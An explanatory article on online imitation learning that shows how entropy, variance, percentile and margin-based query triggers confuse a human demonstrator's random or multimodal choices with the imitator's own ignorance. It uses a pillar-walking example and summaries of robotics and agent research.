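# Mistaking a random or multimodal human demonstrator for a model's own ignorance

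## What an imitator can be unsure about

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system (the *imitator*) learns to act by copying a person who already knows how (the *demonstrator*). Designers use it when showing good behaviour is easier than writing down a score that rewards it. A faithful imitator takes each action with the same probability as the demonstrator would in the same situation.

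Many imitators learn from a fixed set of recordings and then act alone. Others keep learning while they act, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a general description of one. At each step, the imitator either picks an action itself or hands the choice to the demonstrator, whose action then takes effect in the world and joins the imitator's data. One such request, with one action as its answer, is a *query*, and the quantity and threshold that decide when the imitator queries are its *trigger*. In the paper's example, a woman looks after a travel agency's clients and tells a booking team what kind of restaurant each client wants that night. An imitator that sends most of these messages itself, and asks her only now and then, saves her some time.

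Her choices are also a little random. Many of her clients like variety, so she asks for local specialities on some nights and not on others, and she could not write down the probabilities she goes by. This is a problem for an imitator that should ask when it is unsure. It can fail to predict her next message because it has not yet learned her habits, or because it has learned them and they include chance.

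### A person and a pillar

Suppose a person walks down a corridor with a pillar in the middle. She passes it on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and she never walks into it. Her behaviour is *multimodal*, meaning it has separate peaks, in this case one on each side of the pillar.

Real walkers come close to this. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians*, Jia, Feliciani and colleagues (2019) had 32 students walk one at a time down a corridor three metres wide, with a cardboard obstacle in the middle that left equal gaps on both sides. The obstacle was taller than the students, so nobody could watch and copy the person in front. Some went left and some went right. An exact half-and-half split is an idealisation, though. In *Fluctuations in pedestrian dynamics routing choices*, Gabbana, Toschi and colleagues (2022) tracked about 100,000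 people passing a support pillar of the football stadium in Eindhoven. The path on one side was nearly straight, and the other curved round the pillar. When fewer than ten people were about, roughly 95% of them took the straight path.

Neither data set records one person passing the same obstacle many times. When a crowd splits, each person may be choosing effectively at random (people do sometimes answer a repeated question inconsistently), or some people may always go left and others always right. An imitator that watches a single walker faces the same two possibilities and needs a way to represent them.

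### Hypotheses and their weights

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. At the pillar, the walker's policy is to go left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.5. The imitator sees only the demonstrator's actions, not the policy, so it keeps a set of candidate policies, its *hypotheses*, and gives each one a weight. The weights it starts with are the *prior*, and the weights after it has seen some of the demonstrator's actions are the *posterior*. Here, an imitator is "sure" of something when its posterior puts all the weight there.

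After each answer, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the demonstrator's action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose the imitator starts with three hypotheses, "always left", "always right" and "fair coin", each with a weight of one third. If the demonstrator goes left, the multipliers are 1, 0 and ½, so the new weights are two thirds, zero and one third. "Always right" can never regain any weight. In the scheme of Cohen and colleagues, the imitator updates only on the demonstrator's actions, because its own actions are no evidence about her.

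The imitator predicts the next action from its *predictive distribution*, the weighted average of the probabilities under its hypotheses. Before the walker moved, the three-hypothesis imitator gave "left" a probability of ½. Afterwards the probability is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ = ⅚.

Averaging is the right way to get a single forecast, but it loses information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a person who knows that a coin is fair with one who knows nothing about its bias and considers every bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of ½, so you can't tell from the forecast alone which person made it.

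The difference between these two people is the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the unpredictability that would remain if one knew the demonstrator's policy in full. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which policy she has, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be just as unsure in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the second. They also point out that the line between the two kinds depends on what the imitator can observe and which hypotheses it considers, so the terms always apply relative to a particular set-up. For robots, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, describe epistemic uncertainty as concerning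 which actions the training demonstrations imply in a situation. Aleatoric uncertainty, in their description, arises when, for instance, demonstrators solve a task in several valid ways, which fits the pillar example well.

### Splitting the entropy

To put numbers on this one needs a measure of unpredictability, and the usual choice is *entropy*. For probabilities p(a) over actions a it is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

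Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in *nats*. It is 0 if one action is certain. For a fair coin it is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions. For the stadium pillar in quiet hours, where the split is 95 to 5, it is about 0.199 nats.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on how anybody arrived at them. Computed on the predictive distribution it therefore mixes both kinds of uncertainty. An old result from information theory separates them again:

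**entropy of the predictive distribution = average entropy of the hypotheses + expected information gain**

The left side is the total uncertainty, or how hard it is for the imitator to predict the next action, for whatever reason. The average entropy of the hypotheses is the aleatoric part. It is how unpredictable the demonstrator would be under each hypothesis, averaged using the posterior weights. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), which examines whether these measures are appropriate, describes the aleatoric part as the uncertainty that would remain if one learned the true hypothesis. The expected information gain, also called *mutual information*, is the epistemic part. It is how much the imitator is expected to learn from one query about which hypothesis is true.

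What a query teaches is naturally defined as the entropy of the weights now minus their expected entropy after the answer. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) show that this equals a difference between two entropies of actions. For the three-hypothesis imitator at the pillar, the weights of one third each have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.099. After either answer they become two thirds and one third, with an entropy of 0.637, so the expected gain is 0.462.

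Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the action reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis by the same amount, on average, as learning the hypothesis reduces uncertainty about the action. One can therefore also take the entropy of the predicted action, 0.693, and subtract the average entropy that would remain if one knew the hypothesis. The remaining entropy is zero under "always left" and "always right" and 0.693 under "fair coin", which averages to 0.231. The difference is again 0.462. This second method is easier because the imitator can compute the result from its present weights, without working through an update for every answer the demonstrator might give.

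*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that the gain can never be negative, so the predictive distribution is always at least as unpredictable as the hypotheses are on average. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) apply the identity to present-day robot controllers and rewrite the gain as an average *KL divergence*. The KL divergence is the average evidence per observation, in nats, for the true distribution against another. Here each hypothesis in turn is treated as the true distribution and compared with the imitator's predictive distribution, and the gain is the average of these divergences. If the hypotheses all match the predictive distribution, an observation can't favour any of them over it, and the gain is zero.

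### Two imitators with the same prediction

Two imitators are at the pillar. The *undecided* imitator gives equal weight to two hypotheses, "always left" and "always right". The *settled* imitator puts all its weight on "fair coin". Both predict left with probability ½. The three-hypothesis imitator from before, which has not yet seen the walker move, also predicts ½ and falls between them.

| Imitator | Weights | Total entropy | Average entropy of the hypotheses | Expected information gain |
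|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | always left ½, always right ½ | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Three-hypothesis | always left ⅓, always right ⅓, fair coin ⅓ | 0.693 | 0.231 | 0.462 |
| Settled | fair coin 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The rows differ only in how they split the same total. For the undecided imitator, the whole 0.693 is ignorance, and a single query removes it if one of its hypotheses is true. If the walker goes left, the imitator rules out "always right" and predicts her next walk with certainty. The settled imitator's weights will not change, however many walks it observes.

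*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same pair with two coins, one known to be fair and one equally likely to land always heads or always tails. The forecast for one toss is the same for both coins, but the forecast for two tosses differs. In the pillar example, the settled imitator gives each of the four possible pairs of walks a probability of ¼, while the undecided imitator gives ½ to left-left, ½ to right-right and 0 to the mixed pairs. For ten lefts in a row, the undecided imitator's probability is ½ and the settled imitator's is 1 in 1,024.

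The point also holds when the split is uneven. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes one agent that believes a coin lands heads two times in three, and another that believes there is a two-thirds chance the coin always lands heads and a one-third chance it never does. Both agents make the same forecast for a single toss, so the total entropy is 0.637 nats for each, but all of it is aleatoric for the first agent and epistemic for the second.

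The confusion also occurs in trained networks. Osband and colleagues generated random two-class problems and compared seven ways of training a neural network on them, measuring how far each network's forecasts fell from the true probabilities. Average errors on single forecasts were nearly the same for all seven, between 0.122 and 0.130, but errors on joint forecasts of ten labels ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. In a follow-on task where the networks made decisions and learned from the results, performance correlated with the quality of the joint forecasts but showed no significant correlation with that of the single ones. These are small artificial problems, but they show that a good score on one-step prediction is weak evidence that a network separates chance from ignorance.

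### Asking too much and asking too little

A rule based only on the 50/50 prediction has to treat the undecided and the settled imitator alike. It either makes both ask or lets both act, so it is wrong about one of them.

Suppose both imitators query the demonstrator at the pillar. The settled one is unsure only about which of her random choices she will make, so each query uses up one of her actions and leaves its posterior unchanged. The queries cause no errors there, because the demonstrator herself acts, and Cohen and colleagues remark that an imitator which always queried would match her perfectly. But they take up time that the imitator was meant to save her, and that she could have spent teaching it something else. They also draw on the same sort of budget as demonstrations, and Römer and colleagues call the large numbers of expert demonstrations that robots currently need prohibitively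 expensive. When they spent a fixed budget of demonstrations where estimated epistemic uncertainty was high, average success on three real-world tasks rose from 39% to 47%.

This error is easy to overlook because it can look like caution. Keller and colleagues point out that some evaluations assume that whoever receives a case from the system always gets it right. A system then earns credit for handing over cases that are merely ambiguous, whether or not it lacked knowledge about them. Keller and colleagues instead hand cases to a second, imperfect policy, so handing over a case brings no expected gain when chance affects both policies equally.

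Suppose instead that both act. The undecided imitator now treats its own ignorance as the walker's randomness and tosses a coin to choose a direction. If she in fact always goes left, it goes right on about half its walks, and the chance that it goes left on ten walks in a row is 1 in 1,024. Practice doesn't help, because only her actions change the weights, and they remain at one half each as long as it doesn't ask her. Römer and colleagues report a similar failing in today's general-purpose robot controllers, which tend to carry out erratic actions confidently in unfamiliar situations when they should abstain or ask for help.

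How much harm this does depends on what one wrong action can do. In the travel agency, some clients want a Michelin-starred restaurant on two nights out of three, and others insist on one every night. An imitator that mistakes an insistent client for an easy-going one will fail to recommend a starred restaurant a third of the time. In the version that Cohen and colleagues simulate, the client quits for good at the first omission, and no further query can bring her back. The chance that she is still a client after three recommendations is therefore 8 in 27, about 30%.

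Where mistakes can't be undone, failing to ask when ignorant is more dangerous than asking unnecessarily, although a designer could reasonably prefer the first error if the demonstrator is hard to consult and mistakes do little harm. Cohen and colleagues lean strongly towards asking, because a demonstrator who gives an action zero probability may have an arbitrarily good reason, and the imitator can't know how good. For example, a walker who never passes on the right may know that the floor there is wet.

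## Why entropy and variance triggers never stop asking a random human

An imitator that leans towards asking should still stop once it has nothing left to learn. The simplest trigger queries the demonstrator whenever the entropy of the predictive distribution exceeds a fixed threshold. If the demonstrator acts randomly, this trigger can keep firing for ever.

Each answer shifts the imitator's posterior towards hypotheses that fit the human's behaviour. As answers accumulate in one situation, the predictive distribution there approaches her own probabilities, provided that the imitator's hypotheses include her policy or one very close to it. Entropy varies smoothly with the probabilities, so the entropy of the predictive distribution approaches that of her policy. If the threshold is below that value, the entropy eventually stays above the threshold, and the imitator queries her on every later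 visit, however many answers she has already given.

The same happens with *predictive variance*, the variance of her next action under the predictive distribution. Suppose the imitator records the walker as passing the pillar one metre to the left (−1) or one metre to the right (+1). If p is the forecast probability of "left", the variance is 4p(1 − p), which settles at 1 square metre for a fair-coin walker. Like entropy, variance splits into a part that shrinks with data (how far apart the hypotheses' average positions are) and a part that doesn't (how much her position varies under each hypothesis). Variance also depends on the size of the pillar. If she has to pass two metres out instead of one, the variance rises to 4 square metres, even though the imitator has just as much information about her.

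### Four queries, or no end of them

Suppose the imitator starts with a *uniform prior* on the walker's probability of going left, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n walks, k of them to the left, its forecast for "left" is (k + 1)/(n + 2). It queries the walker whenever the entropy of the forecast exceeds 0.5 nats. The table compares a walker who always goes left with a fair-coin walker whose first four walks happen to alternate.

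| Walks seen | Always left: forecast for "left" | Entropy | Left, right, left, right: forecast for "left" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.637 | 2/3 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.562 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.5004 | 3/5 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 0.451 | 1/2 | 0.693 |

With the always-left walker, entropy is just above the threshold after the third answer and below it after the fourth, so the trigger stops firing after four queries. With the fair-coin walker, it normally never stops. After a hundred walks split evenly between left and right, the forecast is still ½ and the entropy is still 0.693 nats, although the expected information gain from one more query has fallen from 0.193 nats at the start to about 0.005.

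The trigger can still stop by chance for a fair-coin walker. One time in eight, her first four walks all go the same way, and the trigger stops just as it does for the always-left walker. Lopsided runs later on raise the total chance of a false stop to about one in seven. These false stops are arguably worse than endless asking, because the imitator then wrongly predicts that she strongly prefers one side and doesn't collect the answers that would correct the error.

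The trigger correctly stops asking the always-left walker, but it stops early, when the imitator still gives "right" a probability of one sixth. If the imitator acts with its forecast probabilities, it will keep going right on about one walk in six, because it gets no more answers to learn from.

An 80/20 split has an entropy of almost exactly 0.5 nats, the trigger's threshold. In the long run, whether the imitator keeps querying a walker therefore depends on how random the walker is. It stops querying one who goes left 85% of the time (entropy 0.423) and keeps querying one who goes left 75% of the time (entropy 0.562), even if it knows both policies equally well.

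### Why a higher threshold doesn't help

Raising the threshold until the trigger tolerates a coin-flipper also stops the imitator from asking in places it knows nothing about. With two actions, entropy can't exceed 0.693, so at or above that threshold the trigger never fires, either at the pillar or in a corridor the imitator has never seen, where its forecast is ½ because it has no data. With a threshold between 0.637 and 0.693, the imitator asks exactly once, whoever the walker is, and then always acts on a forecast of two thirds. Lower thresholds make the imitator learn more before it stops asking, but there are also more people it never stops asking.

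If the walker could also turn back, an entropy threshold of 0.9 would separate total ignorance (ln 3, or 1.099) from a coin-flip between left and right (0.693). But the imitator from the previous section, undecided between "always left" and "always right", also has an entropy of only 0.693, so with that threshold it would never make the single query it needs.

A single threshold works only if it is higher than the demonstrator's own entropy in every situation and lower than the entropy produced by any ignorance worth resolving. This is easiest when she is equally random everywhere. Houlsby and colleagues note that *maximum entropy sampling*, which picks the most unpredictable observation, was designed for problems where the noise is the same at every input. The noise then adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change which input ranks highest. They write that where noise varies,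 the method fails to distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the observation. In their test with a block of noisy points it performed poorly, but on noise-free data it matched a method that chooses by expected information gain.

*Synbols* (2020) tested this at larger scale, with a network that learned to recognise printed symbols and chose which images to have labelled. In one version, a tenth of the images contained no symbol, so nobody could have predicted their labels from the picture. Choosing by entropy used 68% of the queries on these blank images, against 4% for choosing by expected information gain. It also gave a worse error score than choosing at random (2.02 against 1.32, where lower is better). Recalibrating the network's probabilities didn't help, because a well-calibrated forecast for a blank image should have high entropy. When the experimenters instead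 corrupted a random tenth of all labels, so that the noise was the same for every image, the two methods scored almost the same (2.03 and 2.05).

In these experiments, the learner ranks a pool of images instead of applying a threshold. The pool can run out of blank images, whereas the walker can come back to the same pillar every day. *Sample Noise Impact on Active Learning* (2021) gives a more everyday example of the same over-selection, a handwritten four that looks like a nine.

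Giving each situation its own threshold, just above the demonstrator's entropy there, would require knowing that entropy, which is one of the things the imitator is trying to learn. With an estimate of it, the imitator could calculate the expected information gain and use that instead. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019) tested a related idea, choosing queries by only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and found it the better criterion.

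### Thresholds set as percentiles

Instead of choosing a threshold by hand, designers often score the trained model on its own training data and set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile, so that the trigger fires on the top 5% of cases. Whether this works at the pillar depends on how many pillars were in the recordings, even though the overall rate of requests looks reasonable.

Suppose the imitator sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of entropy across 100 recorded situations. Most are empty corridors, where the walker goes straight on and the entropy is close to 0. The rest are pillars, where the entropy is 0.693. The imitator learns the same things about the walker whether there are four pillars or ten, but its threshold changes. With four, the 95th percentile falls among the corridors, so the threshold is close to 0 and the imitator asks at every pillar forever. With ten, it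 falls among the pillars, so the threshold is 0.693. No two-way choice can exceed that, so the imitator never asks about one, even in a building it has never seen.

Recomputing the percentile as the model improves makes the problem worse, because some scores are always in the top 5%. The clearest examples come from methods for rationing computation, where this is useful. *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) describes a language model that does extra processing on *tokens* (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) whose entropy exceeds the 95th percentile of an ordinary run, to reach a rate of about 5%. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that recomputes the cut-off for each answer, for example to select the 10% of its tokens with the highest entropy, and presents it as an advantage that the threshold "remains active when the policy becomes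 more confident". A trigger that calls a human in this way keeps making requests however much the model has learned.

Adapting the threshold can still help if the score is good. *AutoIntervene* (2026) recomputes a robot's thresholds in each round of training, using successful demonstrations held out from that round. Its score rates how well the demonstrations support what the robot is doing, not how unpredictable the next action is, so a random demonstrator should affect it less.

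### Recent systems that turn entropy into a request for help

Several systems published in 2025 and 2026 use entropy, or something close to it, in deciding when to seek help. The most direct case is ASK, which Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues built to help a trained policy cross a grid with holes in it (*When to ASK*, 2026). The helper is a language model, not a person. ASK runs the policy 100 times with parts of its network randomly switched off, estimates the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from the differences between the runs, and adds them together. By the identity in the previous section, the sum is the total entropy, so separating the two parts has no effect on the trigger. Monteiro and colleagues combine them on purpose, and count "multiple valid paths" as a reason to ask.

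On maps the same size as the training maps, ASK consulted the helper on 0% to 59% of steps, depending on the helper and the map. At the top of that range, the helper's advice differed from the policy's own move only 0.13% of the time, and the average reward was 0.79 with or without help. Many of these requests look unnecessary, although the helper saw the policy's suggestion before answering and may have simply agreed with it. On maps smaller than the training maps, ASK consulted the helper on 100% of steps in every configuration. With the two largest language models, this raised the average reward on the smallest maps from 0 to 0.95, but it doesn't show that the trigger can identify which steps need help. The policy also doesn't learn from the answers, so asking can't make it less uncertain when it returns to the same state.

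*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trains a small network to predict from uncertainty measures whether a robot needs help. The robot is controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, in this case as a sequence of tokens. For every token in the sequence, the network reads the entropy, how improbable the chosen token was, and separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Both estimates come from a single model, by treating its raw output scores as amounts of evidence. The epistemic estimate therefore reflects how large those raw scores are, not whether several hypotheses about the demonstrator disagree.

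The tests used a robot arm on four kitchen tasks, such as lifting a carrot, with 160 runs under familiar conditions and 469 with moved or unfamiliar objects. An annotator marked each step as needing help if the robot's action did not contribute to the task. On the familiar runs, the classifier trained on these marks was correct on 89% of steps. Karli and colleagues compared it with a plain entropy threshold, calibrated to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The threshold was correct on 48% of steps, and only about a third of its requests were at steps that needed help. It asked for help in every run that failed, but its accuracy over whole runs was only 45%, the same as the share of runs that failed, so it must also have asked for help in every successful run.

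One would expect this if much of the entropy were harmless, but the experiment can't show that ambiguity was the cause. The marks record lack of progress, and no condition separates steps where the robot had several good options from steps where it didn't know what to do. Unlike the threshold, the classifier can learn to ignore harmless wavering, because the annotator will mark no need for help if the robot wavers between two good grasps and then lifts the carrot. How far it learned to do this is unknown.

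Other work on robots has the same gap. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows a driving episode in which a preset uncertainty threshold missed a real hazard and later triggered a request for help when the car was behaving correctly. The paper attributes this to the fixed threshold not keeping up with the changing policy, and replaces the score with a learned prediction of when the human would step in. By the argument above, replacing the score matters more than making the threshold adaptive. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) puts a threshold on the entropy of sampled robot actions, although it notes that a robot may avoid an obstacle on the left or the right.

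A model can have high entropy over where to click on a screen when the choice doesn't matter. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) studies models that operate a computer by writing the coordinates of each click digit by digit. In one correct click, the model was sure of the hundreds digit but spread the last digit almost evenly over ten neighbouring pixels, all presumably inside the same button. Its average entropy per digit was 1.41, higher than the 0.92 of a wrong click in which the model split its probability between places 100 pixels apart. Weighting each digit by its place value changes the scores to 0.35 for the correct click and 1.90 for the wrong one. This improved the ranking of right and wrong clicks for all eight models tested. A click counted as right if it landed in the target box. The weighting works because Li and colleagues knew in advance that small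 distances rarely matter. Two equally good buttons at opposite ends of the screen would still look like serious doubt, as left and right do at the pillar.

### When asking about ambiguity is right

Work on chatbots and software agents often seems to give the opposite advice. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) treats an ambiguous question, such as who won "the championship" in a given year, as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and recommends asking the user what they meant. Missing knowledge needs other remedies, such as looking up the answer.

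The disagreement is mostly about words. A user who asks about a championship has a particular one in mind, and one reply identifies it for the rest of the conversation. The fair-coin walker chooses a side at random each time, so her answer today gives almost no information about which side she will choose tomorrow.

Raw entropy is a poor guide to when an agent should ask the user a question. *CLAIM* (2026) starts from a threshold on the entropy of a model's possible answers, but reports that some high-entropy questions can be answered on reasonable assumptions, while others get consistent answers even though essential information is missing. It therefore adds a separate judgement of whether the question is complete, and another model to decide when this judgement and the entropy threshold disagree. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the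 agent report its confidence in its next action and its doubt about whether the request is complete, and only the doubt triggers a question. An agent that is unsure which of many similar products to pick therefore does not ask the user for that reason alone.

His tests come closer than the others to separating the cases, because he deliberately left out details from half of the tasks. On simulated household tasks, the split raised the F1 score, which balances justified and missed questions, by 73% on average over a single confidence number. But the tests compare complete requests with incomplete ones, not a random user with an unfamiliar user. The confidence that agents report also needs checking. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that it did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps elapsed.

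## Equally good options and triggers that look for one best action

An imitator can aim either to always take the action the demonstrator favours in each situation or to take each action as often as she does. If she always does the same thing in the same situation, both aims lead to the same behaviour. But if she passes the pillar on the left 75% of the time and on the right otherwise, an imitator that takes her favoured action always goes left, while one that matches her probabilities goes right on one walk in four.

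Which aim makes sense depends on why she sometimes goes right. If she does it by mistake, an imitator that matches her copies her mistakes too. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues take this view in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), where they treat a human's answers as noisy suggestions and try to learn the policy that always takes her most probable action. But if she goes right on purpose, that policy misrepresents her. In the travel agency, a client who wants a Michelin-starred restaurant on two nights out of three would get one every night.

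A tie is a problem only for an imitator that looks for a best action. Suppose an imitator has seen enough walks to narrow the probability of "left" to between 0.48 and 0.52. That is nearly enough to match the walker, because any value in that range is within four percentage points of the truth. But it doesn't show which action is best, because left is best at 0.52 and right is best at 0.48. If the true probability is exactly ½, there is no single best action to find, however many walks the imitator sees.

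### Confidence-Based Autonomy

Robotics researchers ran into this problem in the 2000s. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe a robot that starts with no knowledge of its task and decides at each step whether to act or ask the demonstrator. A classifier trained on the demonstrator's past choices selects the most likely action for the current situation from a short list and gives a confidence score.

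The robot asks the demonstrator for help when a situation counts as unfamiliar or ambiguous. A situation counts as unfamiliar if it is more than three times as far from everything she has shown the robot as neighbouring demonstrations are from each other on average. It counts as ambiguous if the confidence score is below a threshold. In either case the robot pauses, the demonstrator picks an action, and the robot adds her choice to its data. She can also correct a wrong action by showing what the robot should have done.

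The robot sets a separate confidence threshold for each boundary between actions, based on its own errors. It trains the classifier on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and uses the average confidence of the wrong answers as the threshold, on the assumption that a future answer with confidence that low is probably wrong too.

This worked well in a simulator where the robot was a car weaving through slower traffic. The car stopped asking for demonstrations after 504 with these thresholds, compared with 1,008 with a single threshold that the researchers had tuned by hand. Training took 1,300 when the demonstrator chose what to show. After the 504 demonstrations, the car still touched other cars during 1.9% of the test drive. Adding the demonstrator's corrections removed the collisions and brought the total to 703 demonstrations. The only demonstrator was one of the researchers, so the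 test shows little about how the method works with different people.

The same method never finishes at the pillar. The classifier is wrong on about half of the held-back walks whatever it predicts, so the threshold settles near its usual confidence there, and new visits keep falling below it. The design deliberately puts regions of conflicting answers below the threshold so that the demonstrator can resolve the conflict, but a walker who chooses at random can't. Chernova and Veloso also mention an older framework, Ask For Help, in which a learner asks for advice when it rates all its actions about equally. A tie between good actions would trigger a request there too.

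Chernova and Veloso (2008), in *Learning equivalent action choices from demonstration*, observe that a teacher who faces equivalent actions often picks one arbitrarily and doesn't pick consistently over time. This breaks the usual assumption that each situation has a single best action, a problem they say earlier methods had overlooked. Chernova's doctoral thesis, *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (2009), uses nearly the same example as the pillar, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. Demonstrations can conflict over which side to take and also over when to turn, since starting anywhere between one metre and half a metre away would do. Chernova writes that the robot would go on collecting demonstrations without limit because of such conflicts.

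### Option classes

Her solution is to let the robot learn that both actions are acceptable. She considers two simpler ways of doing this. The demonstrator could have an extra action called "Random" to choose, but she would then have to use it consistently, which is the original difficulty again. Or she could list every acceptable action each time the robot asks, which is more work for her. Chernova's method instead leaves the demonstrator to pick one action as usual and looks for conflicts in the data. Each time the robot retrains, it goes through these steps:

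1. It trains the classifier on all demonstrations and collects the ones that fall below the confidence threshold.
2. It links any two of these that lie close together (within 1.5 times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations), which produces clusters.
3. If a cluster has more than three demonstrations and at least two different actions, it temporarily relabels them all as a new *option class*, for example "left or right".
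4. It retrains the classifier with the new labels and uses the result to act. Inside an option class, it chooses among the actions in proportion to how often they occur in the cluster.
5. It restores the original labels, so that a class which appeared only because data were scarce can disappear at the next update.

Under a further rule, a "left" demonstration that the classifier assigns to "left or right" doesn't count as an error. It therefore no longer raises the threshold, and the requests stop.

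Chernova tested this on a small humanoid robot that located a coloured post with a noisy camera and had to get round it by stepping forward, left or right, about 10 cm at a time. Whenever several steps were equally good, the demonstrator chose among them at random. Chernova recorded 50 passes and fed them to each method 20 times, in a different random order each time. The robot ended up confident everywhere in 20% of the runs without option classes and in 90% with them. Option classes also reduced the average number of demonstrations from 100 to 67. Most of the reduction came from the areas around the post where the demonstrator's choices conflicted, which took 43 demonstrations without option classes and 15 with them.

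Because the recordings were finite, the experiment couldn't show requests continuing forever, but the persistent requests in those areas are what one would expect from the argument. The experiment measured whether the robot stopped asking, not whether it went left and right as often as the demonstrator. In one of the resulting policies, the classifier happened to find a clean boundary in front of the post, so the robot leaned slightly right and the policy had no "left or right" class. That policy got the real robot round the post as well as the others did.

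An option class can form too early for an imitator meant to match the demonstrator. Suppose it forms from the minimum of four answers, given by a walker who picks either side with equal probability. Of the 16 possible sequences, 14 contain both sides, and 8 of those split three to one. So more often than not, the robot would go one way three times out of four and, now confident, would not ask again.

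Option classes also assume that every action in a conflict is good. As Chernova points out, the robot cannot tell free choices from slips or sensor noise. If the demonstrator always means to go left but steps right by mistake in one of the four answers in a cluster, the robot learns to go right a quarter of the time. If the floor on the right is sometimes wet and the robot cannot sense water, her careful choices look random, and the robot will sometimes walk into the puddle.

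Some newer methods still test for unfamiliarity but no longer for ambiguity. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) decides when to query based on how well past data cover the situations the robot reaches. It sets its threshold once, using a statistical calibration that lets the user choose the expected query rate. Coverage doesn't depend on which way the walker goes, so her randomness can't keep such a trigger firing. For the same reason, the trigger can't detect that one answer at a pillar is too few to learn her probabilities. ThriftyDAgger, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes it, also queries in risky situations, where the robot's estimated chance of completing the task is low. Two equally good ways round a pillar leave that chance high, so the risk test doesn't trigger a query.

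### Asking until one action is ahead

For an imitator meant to choose the best action, a better trigger compares the strength of the demonstrator's preference with the imitator's uncertainty about it. The *margin* in a situation is the probability of her most likely action minus that of the next most likely. The margin is 0.9 for the stadium pillar in quiet hours, where the split is 95 to 5, and 0 for a fair-coin walker.

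In the method of Sekhari and colleagues, the imitator keeps track of every model that still fits the demonstrator's answers. A model fits if its predictions in the situations where the imitator queried stay close enough to the imitator's own forecasts at the time (the total squared difference may not exceed a fixed budget). In each new situation, the imitator finds the fitting model whose prediction is furthest from its current forecast and calls that distance Δ. With two actions, the rule is then:

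**query if the margin of the forecast ≤ Δ**

If the margin is smaller than Δ, at least one fitting model favours the other action, so it is still unclear which action she favours. If the margin is larger, all fitting models favour the same action, and the imitator takes it without asking. With more than two actions, the rule compares the gap between the top two with a multiple of Δ.

Unlike a fixed entropy threshold, Δ shrinks as answers come in, and how fast it shrinks determines how many queries a walker with margin m needs. If each walk to the left scores +1 and each walk to the right scores −1, the average score over n walks tends to the difference between her two probabilities, which has size m, and is typically off by about 1/√n. The imitator can tell which side she favours once this error is smaller than m, which takes more than about 1/m² walks. The trigger's query count also scales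 as 1/m². At a single pillar, the squared differences over n queries add up to about nΔ², so a budget C gives Δ = √(C/n), and the queries stop when n passes C/m².

The table gives 1/m² for several walkers and compares the margin trigger with the previous section's entropy trigger, which had a threshold of 0.5 nats.

| Walker's split | Margin m | Answers needed, roughly 1/m² | Does the entropy trigger stop in the long run? |
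|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| 75 / 25 | 0.5 | 4 | No |
| 60 / 40 | 0.2 | 25 | No |
| 51 / 49 | 0.02 | 2,500 | No |
| 50 / 50 | 0 | No number is enough | No |

These figures are rough estimates. To be about 95% sure of the favourite, the imitator needs roughly four times as many answers. The constants in Sekhari and colleagues' theorem are far more conservative, giving a budget C above 900 for a run of a thousand rounds at 95% confidence. In their experiments, Sekhari and colleagues replaced the budget with a penalty and tuned its weight.

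The margin trigger is a clear improvement for walkers with a preference, but it doesn't help with a tie. The method sets the budget so that, with high probability, the true model always remains among the fitting ones. A fair-coin walker's true margin is 0, so the distance from the forecast to the truth equals the forecast's margin. As long as the true model is among the fitting ones, this distance can't exceed Δ. The imitator queries whenever the forecast's margin is at most Δ, so it queries her on every visit. The entropy trigger stopped by accident for about one fair-coin walker in seven, whereas this one almost never stops.

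The guarantee that Sekhari and colleagues prove has the same weakness. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most about

T(ε) + R × E / ε²

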